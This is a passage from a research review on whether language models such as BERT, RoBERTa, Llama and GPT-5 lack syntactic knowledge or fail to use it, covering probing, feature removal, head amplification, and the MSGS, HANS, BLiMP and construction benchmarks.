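| Syntactic role of the word | 71.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Detailed word category | 78.3 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Broad word category (noun, verb, …) | 84.4 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
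| Type of name (person, place, …) | 90.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

Probes detected broad word categories and the starts of phrases about equally well. But compared with random removal, removing the word categories lowered prediction accuracy by 21 more points, while removing the phrase starts lowered it by less than one more point. When Elazar and colleagues ran the same test on visible words, removing phrase boundaries slightly improved the predictions. Across the six features in that version, probe accuracy had practically no correlation with how important a feature was to the predictions.

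The row for syntactic roles shows why the random control is necessary. Accuracy collapsed, but just as far after random removal, because the procedure had removed almost the entire vector. The phrase-boundary result is also limited, because the researchers removed the information at the end of BERT's processing and BERT may have used it in an earlier layer.

For grammatical number, the same method gives good evidence that BERT uses what the probe finds. When Lasri and colleagues erased number from the subject's vector, BERT became worse at choosing the correct verb form. Erasing it at the subject hurt performance only up to the eighth layer, and erasing it at the verb's position hurt performance only after the ninth, so the information must have moved from the subject to the verb's position before then. BERT encodes number in different directions for nouns and verbs. Removing the verb directions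 from a noun did not hurt performance, so the earlier drop was not simply the result of altering a vector.

They also blocked attention between words. Accuracy fell by only about 10 points when the verb's position could not attend to the subject, but by up to 40 when no word could. Most of the information therefore reached the verb through other words, which is another reason to be cautious about the attention map in the symmetry study.

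### Amplifying part of a model

Removing a feature shows whether a model depends on it. To test whether a model underuses a feature it has, a researcher can strengthen the parts of the model that carry it. Kumon and Yanaka (2026) did this in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* with Pythia 1B, a generative model with a billion parameters.

The researchers first had to find the relevant components of the model. The sentence "The man knows who the teacher liked" can end there, because "who" is the object of "liked", but "The man knows that the teacher liked" still needs an object such as "her". The researchers ran the model on both versions, copied the output of one component from one run into the other, and measured how far the prediction shifted. The same three attention heads (a head is one of the parallel attention averages in a layer) had large effects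 in seven constructions of this kind. The researchers found no such shared mechanism for "any", one of the few phenomena on which BERT failed to learn the right rule from ambiguous examples.

They then multiplied the output of the three heads by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and tested Pythia on BLiMP. Higher factors generally improved its scores on constructions with a missing object, unless those scores were already near the maximum. Subject–verb agreement improved too, but only where a phrase or clause separated the subject from the verb. Since the heads had been chosen for a different construction, they probably help connect distant words more generally.

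Amplification adds no new training, so if it makes a model more accurate, the model must already have computed something useful and given it too little weight. Such a gain is some of the most direct evidence for unused knowledge, but the effect on inference was small. For HANS, Kumon and Yanaka switched to another generative model, Gemma 3 1B IT, and amplified its heads that handle missing objects. Accuracy rose from 52.3% to 54.9%, where guessing would score 50%. They ran each experiment once and reported no comparison with randomly chosen heads, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on which heads were amplified.

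Researchers can also scale attention heads in BERT, so the method applies there. However, the particular heads identified in Pythia and Gemma do not carry over, and the size of the effect may not either, because those models only process text from left to right. The removal experiments are better evidence about BERT.

### Features that a model has but does not prefer

A model can also use a feature in one task and ignore it in another where a shortcut is available. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test for this, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS). It pairs each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features to make 20 classification tasks.

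| Linguistic feature | Surface feature |
|---|---|
| Has an irregular past-tense verb, such as "slept" | Begins with "the" |
| Has an adjective | Is longer than a set number of words |
| Has a verb or adjective like "eager" in "Sue is eager to sleep", not like "likely" in "Sue is likely to sleep" | Contains "the" |
| Has a main verb ending in "-ing" | Has "the" before "a" |
| | Has Capitals Like A Title |

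As in Warstadt and Bowman's experiments, every training example fits both a linguistic rule and a surface rule, but the two give different answers on the test sentences. One task pairs a main verb in "-ing" with the word "the":

| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | Yes | Yes | 1 |
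| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | No | No | 0 |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | Yes | No | 1 |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | No | Yes | 0 |

All four sentences contain a verb in "-ing", so the classifier can't apply the linguistic rule by looking for those letters. It has to determine which verb is the main one. The test sentences also differ in structure from the training sentences, which makes it harder to succeed by memorising a template.

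The linguistic bias score is the Matthews correlation between the classifier's answers and the linguistic labels on the test sentences. Let TP and TN be the numbers of sentences that it correctly labels 1 and 0, and FP and FN the numbers that it wrongly labels 1 and 0. Then

score = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A classifier that always follows the linguistic rule scores 1, and one that always follows the surface rule scores −1. If a classifier is equally accurate on both labels, its score is twice its accuracy minus 1, so 75% accuracy gives 0.5 and 25% gives −0.5. A score of 0 means that the classifier's predictions don't match either rule more than the other overall, though it could be following some third rule.

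A low score would mean little if the model could not detect the linguistic feature at all. Each of the nine features therefore has a control task, in which the training examples fit only that feature. Warstadt and colleagues left out any result for which the same model, with the same fine-tuning settings, scored below 0.7 on the control task for either the linguistic or the surface feature. They also ran versions in which 0.1% (ten of 10,000), 0.3% or 1% of the training examples had only one of the two features and were labelled according to whether they had the linguistic one.

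They pretrained twelve RoBERTa models, three on each of four amounts of text, and also tested the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

| Words of pretraining | Rule learned from ambiguous examples alone | Counterexamples needed before the linguistic rule overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Mostly surface | More than 1% |
| 10 million | Mostly surface | 0.3% to 1% |
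| 100 million | Mostly surface | 0.3% to 1% |
| 1 billion | Mostly surface | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Often linguistic, but surface much of the time | Few or none |

Most models did almost perfectly on most of the control tasks, but those pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly on adjectives and the "eager" construction. The models could therefore represent most of the features after relatively little pretraining, but began to rely on them over surface features only somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words. In the task above, the largest model usually classified sentences by the form of the main verb, even though the word "the" predicted every training label.

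Fine-tuning on a control task changes the whole model, so the model could learn part of the feature then. Passing the control therefore shows that the feature was easy to learn, but not necessarily that pretraining had taught it. Also, the jump at 30 billion words was seen in only one model, which another team had trained on a wider range of text, including news and web pages.

The preference depended heavily on the shortcut. Most models favoured the linguistic rule over sentence length, even without counterexamples, but strongly favoured capital letters over the linguistic rule. This may help explain why BERT mostly used structural rules rather than word-order rules in Warstadt and Bowman's experiments but relied on word overlap on MNLI. Models may have preferences only between particular pairs of features, rather than a general preference for linguistic or surface features. BERT's 3.3 billion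 words of pretraining put it in the range where the change occurs, but Warstadt and colleagues did not test BERT.

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition for models trained on small amounts of text, later used MSGS as one of its tests. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that most scores were negative, but that a modified BERT called ELC-BERT and a model called Contextualizer did much better on some tasks. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) gives ELC-BERT overall scores of only −0.01 and 0.10, and notes that later rounds of the competition dropped MSGS.

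### Why an available feature loses to a shortcut

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked why BERT, after fine-tuning on MNLI, mostly relies on the shortcut of word overlap, even though probes can recover who did what to whom from its vectors with over 90% accuracy. They proposed that whether a model adopts a feature depends on how easy the feature is to extract compared with the shortcut, and on how many training examples contradict the shortcut.

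Accuracy is a poor measure of how easily a probe learns a feature, because a probe may eventually reach 95% on both an easy feature and a hard one. One alternative is to calculate how many bits it would take to transmit the labels to someone who already has the model's vectors. The labels take few bits if a probe can learn the feature from a few examples.

Lovering and colleagues first trained a small network on sequences of ten numbers, with the presence of a 2 as the shortcut. When the right rule was equally simple (the sequence contains a 1), the network made no errors once 0.1% of the examples contradicted the shortcut. When the rule was that the first and last numbers match, which took about a thousand times as many bits as the shortcut, the network still failed when a large proportion of the examples contradicted the shortcut. They then tested BERT and other pretrained models on 20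 grammatical tasks, and again found that models needed less evidence to adopt features that were easier to extract.

Probes are more useful when they measure how easily a feature can be extracted relative to the alternatives, because this gives some indication of what the model will learn next. Knowing only that a feature can be extracted tells us little about the model's behaviour. The difference between a missing feature and an unused one is therefore partly a matter of degree. If a feature is very hard to extract and the task has few examples, the model may behave as if the feature were absent.

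### Results that would separate the two

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, worked out what each explanation predicts for BERT's failures on HANS. If BERT has the relevant syntax but does not learn to use it from MNLI, training on a few examples of one construction should improve its performance on others too. If BERT lacks the syntax, it should need many examples of each construction, and training on one should help little with the others.

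They took sentences from MNLI, swapped the subject and object, and labelled the result as not following from the original. About 400 such examples, roughly 0.1% of the training set, were enough for BERT to get every subject–object swap in HANS right. About 100 were not. Other constructions improved as well (accuracy in per cent, where word overlap gives the wrong answer):

| First sentence | Does not imply | Before | After |
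|---|---|---|---|
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw | The banker called the tourists | 33 | 83 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors | The doctors saw the manager | 41 | 89 |
| The managers heard the secretary resigned | The managers heard the secretary | 2 | 50 |

BERT also became less accurate on pairs for which word overlap gives the right answer, so part of the gain, but not all of it, could come from answering "no" more often. With the best set of examples, BERT was about equally accurate on both kinds of pair and well above 50%. A model that had only shifted towards "no" would have lost as much accuracy on one kind as it gained on the other. Adding sentences with their words in random order did not help.

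By contrast, BERT got only 13% of the invalid passive inferences right even after training on about 1,200 swapped examples, and training on examples made from passives worked no better. Min and colleagues concluded that BERT probably has the syntax for relative clauses and prepositional phrases but doesn't use it, and that it may lack what it needs for passives.

Their method would be risky for symmetric verbs such as "meet". They labelled every swapped sentence as not following from the original, even though they acknowledge that if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer. The mislabelled examples did not reduce accuracy on MNLI, but a model trained on them could learn to reject valid conclusions about "meet".

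For "each other", no single test would settle the matter, but a combination of three would come close:

| Test | If BERT lacks the mutual reading | If BERT has it but does not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for who acted on whom, using verbs absent from the probe's training | No better than with shuffled labels | Clearly better, even on sentences that BERT gets wrong |
| Remove the directions that the probe found | There is nothing to remove | BERT's answers change no more than after random removal |
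| Fine-tune on a few "each other" sentences with some verbs | Only those verbs improve | Other verbs improve too |

The fine-tuning examples should include sentences such as "The nurse and the pilot washed each other's cars", which does not imply that the pilot washed the nurse. Otherwise BERT could learn to answer "yes" whenever a sentence contains "each other", and the improvement on other verbs would not show that it already had the mutual reading. The hybrid's feature training raises a similar doubt, since BERT's vectors almost certainly contained information about the presence of "each other" before it was trained to predict that feature.

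The results could also differ between verbs. Removing the directions might change BERT's answers for "photographed" but not for "pushed", even though the probe succeeds with both. BERT would then fail to generalise systematically because it uses the mutual reading for only one verb, despite having it for both.

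## Whether more training data and larger models remove the failures

The best-documented failures come from studies published between 2019 and 2022 on BERT and models of similar size. One explanation is that these models were too small and were trained on too little text. If so, the failures should disappear as models and their training data grow. The other explanation is that learning by word prediction itself causes the failures. In that case, a larger model would memorise more patterns and make fewer errors, but it would still fail on words and combinations too rare to fit any of those patterns.

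Results for BERT can't settle whether more training data and larger models remove the failures. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) argues that language models are still much worse than people at inference that depends on word meaning and on knowledge of many fields. But some of its evidence comes from experiments on BERT, and the largest models since then have thousands of times as many parameters. Scale also seems to help. In the MSGS experiments, RoBERTa relied more on linguistic rules after more pretraining, and adding syntax brackets helped billion-parameter models less than smaller ones.

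### Scores on grammatical pairs

Graichen and colleagues collected 3,074 results from 337 papers published up to July 2025. BERT accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants for 58%, so the research covers small models much better than large ones.

For English, they compared BLiMP scores from 25 papers. The median was above 85% for every kind of agreement and below 75% for six other categories, including these four:

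| Category | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Binding (what a pronoun can refer to) | Carlos said that Lori helped him. | Carlos said that Lori helped himself. |
| Argument structure (what a verb can combine with) | Rose wasn't disturbing Mark. | Rose wasn't boasting Mark. |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than six guys. | No boy knew at most six guys. |
| Islands (phrases that a question word can't leave) | Whose hat should Tonya wear? | Whose should Tonya wear hat? |

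These medians include some very weak models. The best model with complete results, RoBERTa-large, matched or beat people in 7 of 11 categories. Models that did well in one category tended to do well in the others, with quantifiers as the main exception. This suggests that many of the low scores reflect a model's overall ability rather than a fixed obstacle in particular constructions.

In a statistical analysis of 134 average scores, an extra trillion tokens of training text was associated with scores about two points higher. This probably understates the effect for small models, because scores rose by roughly the same amount each time the text grew by the same factor. Models that read only from left to right scored about nine points lower than two-way models like BERT trained on the same amount of text. But researchers had tested only left-to-right models above about a billion parameters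 and 30 billion training tokens, so it is unclear whether two-way models would still score higher at that scale.

Across 113 languages, accuracy rose by about 6.5 points with each step up a scale of digital support, which measures the data and tools available for a language. More training data probably explains part of this, although the tests also differ between languages.

Graichen and colleagues warn that BLiMP's average gives equal weight to very different cases, which can hide differences in difficulty and importance. BLiMP tests only grammaticality, so a model could get every sentence pair right without inferring from "each other" that an act was mutual. Graichen and colleagues' review leaves open whether larger models generalise better or have memorised more.

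### HANS after BERT

HANS does test inference, and some later models do much better on it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested both. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, gave HANS pairs to generative models without fine-tuning them. In two of their conditions, the prompt contained three MNLI examples, either with the answers alone or with the reasoning written out. Accuracy in per cent:

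| Model | All heuristics, where right | Lexical overlap, where wrong | Subsequence, where wrong | Constituent, where wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99 | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| RoBERTa | 99 | 80.5 | 30.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama 2 70B, answers only | 100 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, written reasoning | 75 | 66.2 | 54.0 | 38.4 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 96 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |

The first figures for BERT and RoBERTa follow from their overall scores of 52.4% and 74.5%.

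BERT's results on HANS vary a lot between runs, but not enough to explain RoBERTa's 80.5% on lexical overlap. Even averaging BERT's best scores on each of the five constructions in the 100-run study gives only 57%. RoBERTa has nearly the same design as BERT, so its larger training text, or other changes in its pretraining, must have removed most of this failure. On the other two heuristics, RoBERTa was still worse than guessing. This isn't visible in its overall score, which averages near-perfect results on half the pairs with about 50% on the other half.

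Ravuru and Srivastava also used a language model to remove surface patterns from sentence pairs without changing the relation between the sentences. They counted a pattern as a shortcut if removing it made the classifier less likely to give the answer associated with that pattern. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six.

Newer encoders (models that, like BERT, read text in both directions) score higher on standard tests, but those scores are a poor guide to performance on HANS. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) reports average scores of 84.7 for BERT and 88.4 for ModernBERT on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. That gain doesn't show whether ModernBERT has a better grasp of word order. In *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, Kannangara and Dutta (2026) trained small models to imitate larger ones. A small version of DeBERTa-v3, a later relative of BERT, scored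 82% on MNLI but only 52% on HANS when trained with the standard method. A Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters scored about the same.

When Kannangara and Dutta increased the number of original fine-tuning examples from 5,000 to 50,000, using a method that adds paraphrases, DeBERTa's HANS score rose by 16 points, to 68%, while its score on MNLI, the ordinary test, rose by only four. *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025) gives a HANS score of 79.1% for a large DeBERTa model, but the models in that paper were selected for accuracy on a different inference test, so the results are only loosely comparable.

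The two Llama 2 rows come from the same model with the same parameters. With answers alone in the prompt, it accepted nearly every inference. With written reasoning, it rejected 53% of the invalid inferences but also a quarter of the valid ones. Its overall accuracy rose from 51% to 64%, so it had some relevant knowledge it did not use when it answered directly.

Yuan and colleagues concluded that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts when they answer directly. For Llama 2, this result is partly due to the smallest model's poor performance. With three examples, the 7-billion-parameter version relied less on word overlap than the 70-billion version, but it was not much better than guessing. It got 59% of the valid inferences and 56% of the invalid ones right.

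In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that larger models in both the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families did better on HANS when the prompt contained examples. They also trained two models from scratch on the same two trillion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model never scored above chance on HANS, while the 70-billion-parameter model soon outscored it on most of the inference tests. Since the training data was the same, this difference must come from size.

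GPT-4 averaged 84.5% on the invalid inferences in HANS, above the 77% that crowd workers scored in the original study. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so BERT's failure on HANS is no reason to think that they fail too.

### Constructions and invented words

Constructions are a closer comparison for "each other", because they also carry meaning. Oba and Sugawara (2026) tested nine constructions in *CxMP*. For example, "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" implies that helping Emma is harder, and "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt" implies that Gianna provided the receipt. For most models, they compared the probability of a true continuation, such as "The one who provided the receipt is Gianna", with that of a false one, such as the same sentence ending in "Nancy". Most items also had a version with the names swapped.

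GPT-5 got most constructions right, while Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters did poorly on some. GPT-5's result may be too favourable. Oba and Sugawara used it to write the sentences, then had a language model, apparently GPT-5 again, judge whether each sentence matched its continuation, and kept only the matches. This filter would remove items that GPT-5 tends to get wrong. The symmetry study's limit on prediction errors similarly favoured whichever model it was applied to. GPT-5 also chose between the two options given in a prompt, so its scores are not directly comparable with the other models' scores.

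Larger models and more training data both helped, but unevenly. In one family of models, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, performance on most constructions stayed near chance until about 1.4 billion parameters, and performance on "let alone" improved only in the largest models. In another family, increasing the training text from 50 to 300 billion tokens made little difference, but performance on every construction improved between 300 billion and a trillion tokens. Training Llama to follow instructions generally improved its performance on who did what to whom but worsened it on "let alone".

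Oba and Sugawara also followed the OLMo 2 models through training. The models' BLiMP scores reached about 80% after roughly 50 billion tokens and then rose by only a point or two. Their scores on constructions kept improving until the end of training, at four to five trillion tokens. A researcher using only BLiMP would have missed this later improvement.

The errors also changed during training. The models were close to guessing at first, then developed biases, such as choosing Gianna as the giver even after the names were swapped. These biases shrank with further training. Llama 2's results on HANS could show part of the same sequence, since the smallest model was near guessing and the largest followed a heuristic. If so, the failures of 2019 to 2022 may belong to a middle stage that a model can get past.

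One result supports the other explanation. Oba and Sugawara replaced the content words in four constructions with invented ones and retested Llama 3.1 70B. Its scores fell sharply, to slightly above chance, though they fell less for the two constructions with prepositions such as "into", which still gave some information. People can get some meaning from such sentences. In an earlier experiment by the psychologist Edward Kako, they interpreted "The rom gorped the blickit to the dax" partly from its form. Much of Llama's success therefore depended on familiar words. But Llama 3.1 70B is only one model, from 2024, and Oba and Sugawara did not test GPT-5 on the invented words.

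### The reversal curse and symmetric verbs

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described a failure they called the reversal curse. They fine-tuned generative models on invented facts of the form "A is B", and the models could not then answer questions that required "B is A". Larger models did no better. GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

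A model trained on "A is B" can fail to retrieve that stored fact in the other direction. Berglund and colleagues noted that models could work out the reverse when the original statement was in the prompt. Left-to-right training on "A is B" teaches a model to predict B from A but not A from B. Increasing model size alone had not reduced the problem, but in 2024 Olga Golovneva and colleagues at Meta did so by also training on text in reverse order, with names kept intact.

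The reversal curse gives no reason to expect models to fail tests of "each other", because these tests put the sentence in the prompt. A model given "The nurse and the pilot photographed each other" and asked whether the pilot photographed the nurse doesn't have to recall anything about them from training.

There is less evidence on symmetric verbs themselves. In Rim and Choi's 2024 study, single runs of Gemini Advanced without fine-tuning on rated sentences followed the human symmetry ratings about as closely as fine-tuned BERT had. This result covers all the sentences rather than just the controlled subset, so it doesn't show whether Gemini treated "each other" consistently.

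### What a high score leaves open

A model may do well because it has read the test before, or because the test contains the same shortcuts as familiar data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tried to separate these explanations with eight generative models and several fine-tuned encoders. They removed all the nouns from test sentences and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

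share kept = (score without nouns − chance) / (normal score − chance).

RoBERTa kept 72% of its advantage on MNLI, so it still got about 73% of the examples right without any nouns. On ANLI, a test designed to defeat such shortcuts, a larger RoBERTa kept only 24%. Every generative model that answered directly also kept much more on MNLI than on ANLI. Size hardly mattered, as two OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters kept 68% and 70% on MNLI, although the larger one scored ten points higher on the normal ANLI test.

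Memorisation doesn't seem to explain this. Models did no better on damaged sentences when the original premise appeared in OLMo's training text. Madaan and colleagues likewise found almost no HANS sentences in the training data of the models they built. Neither check would catch paraphrases, and the training data of many commercial models is secret.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then wrote new items from Wikipedia text that was too recent for any of the models to have read. Some followed MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The results for OLMo 3 32B, in per cent:

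| | MNLI style | Without the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on complete sentences | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| Advantage kept without nouns | 75 | 57 |
| Advantage kept with only nouns and verbs | 50 | 62 |

On complete sentences, the model made one error in 168 items of the first kind and three in 148 of the second. These are too few errors to tell whether it treats the two kinds differently. On the damaged sentences there is a clear difference, which reverses when function words such as "not" are removed. All eight models showed the original difference, and all seven given the second test showed the reversal.

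This doesn't mean the models needed the shortcuts, because they got 93% to 98% of the complete items right without the best-known cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that a benchmark score "neither confirms nor refutes understanding". The one model that reasoned before answering, Grok 4.7, kept about as much on ANLI as on MNLI, but they tested it on only 400 items per task, so it is too early to say that reasoning removes the difference.

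Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI items, and some of its lost accuracy came from this preference rather than from lost information. It kept 22% of its advantage by raw accuracy, but 49% after correction for the preference. A test of "each other" needs the same correction, because a model that tends to answer "yes" may still distinguish the sentences.

Models can also answer from background knowledge instead of the text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that models answered many biomedical questions correctly without the passage that contained the evidence. Larger models have more such knowledge, so their success with a familiar verb such as "marry" is weaker evidence that they use "each other" than the same success was for BERT.

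Low scores can mislead too. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) tested whether models infer that something unusual happened when a sentence says "caused the car to stop" instead of "stopped the car". DeBERTa got none of the 188 items right because it always answered "neutral", which the test never counted as correct. But "neutral" is a defensible answer, because the wording suggests an unusual event without guaranteeing one.

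### Repeating the controlled test on current models

The original 400 symmetry sentences are public, so a new test needs new sentences. It should keep the controlled groups with and without "each other" from the improved version of the symmetry study, and add groups of matched sentences with invented verbs. Longer sentences would help keep scores from reaching the maximum, as long as people still get them right.

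A researcher would compare small and large models from one family at several points in training to separate the effect of size from that of data. The OLMo models suit this comparison because their developers publish the training text and, for OLMo 2, many intermediate versions. The researcher could count how often each verb occurs with "each other" in that text and check whether errors concentrate on the rare combinations. The researcher should also run the same test on the strongest commercial models, with and without reasoning, to see whether any failures remain.

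The test needs many verbs, because a strong model may fail on only a few. If the model handles "each other" incorrectly with 5% of verbs, a test with 20 verbs has a 36% chance of including none of those verbs (0.95²⁰), but a test with 60 has a 5% chance.

If the failures were due to small model size and limited training data, the variance of the ratings within the "each other" groups should fall towards zero with scale, and accuracy with invented verbs should catch up with accuracy with familiar ones. If the failures come from the way the models learn, scores on common verbs would improve with scale, but the gap to rare and invented verbs would stay about the same, even in the largest models. If the gap disappeared only when the models reasoned before answering, that would mean they can work out the mutual reading but don't apply it reliably when they answer directly.
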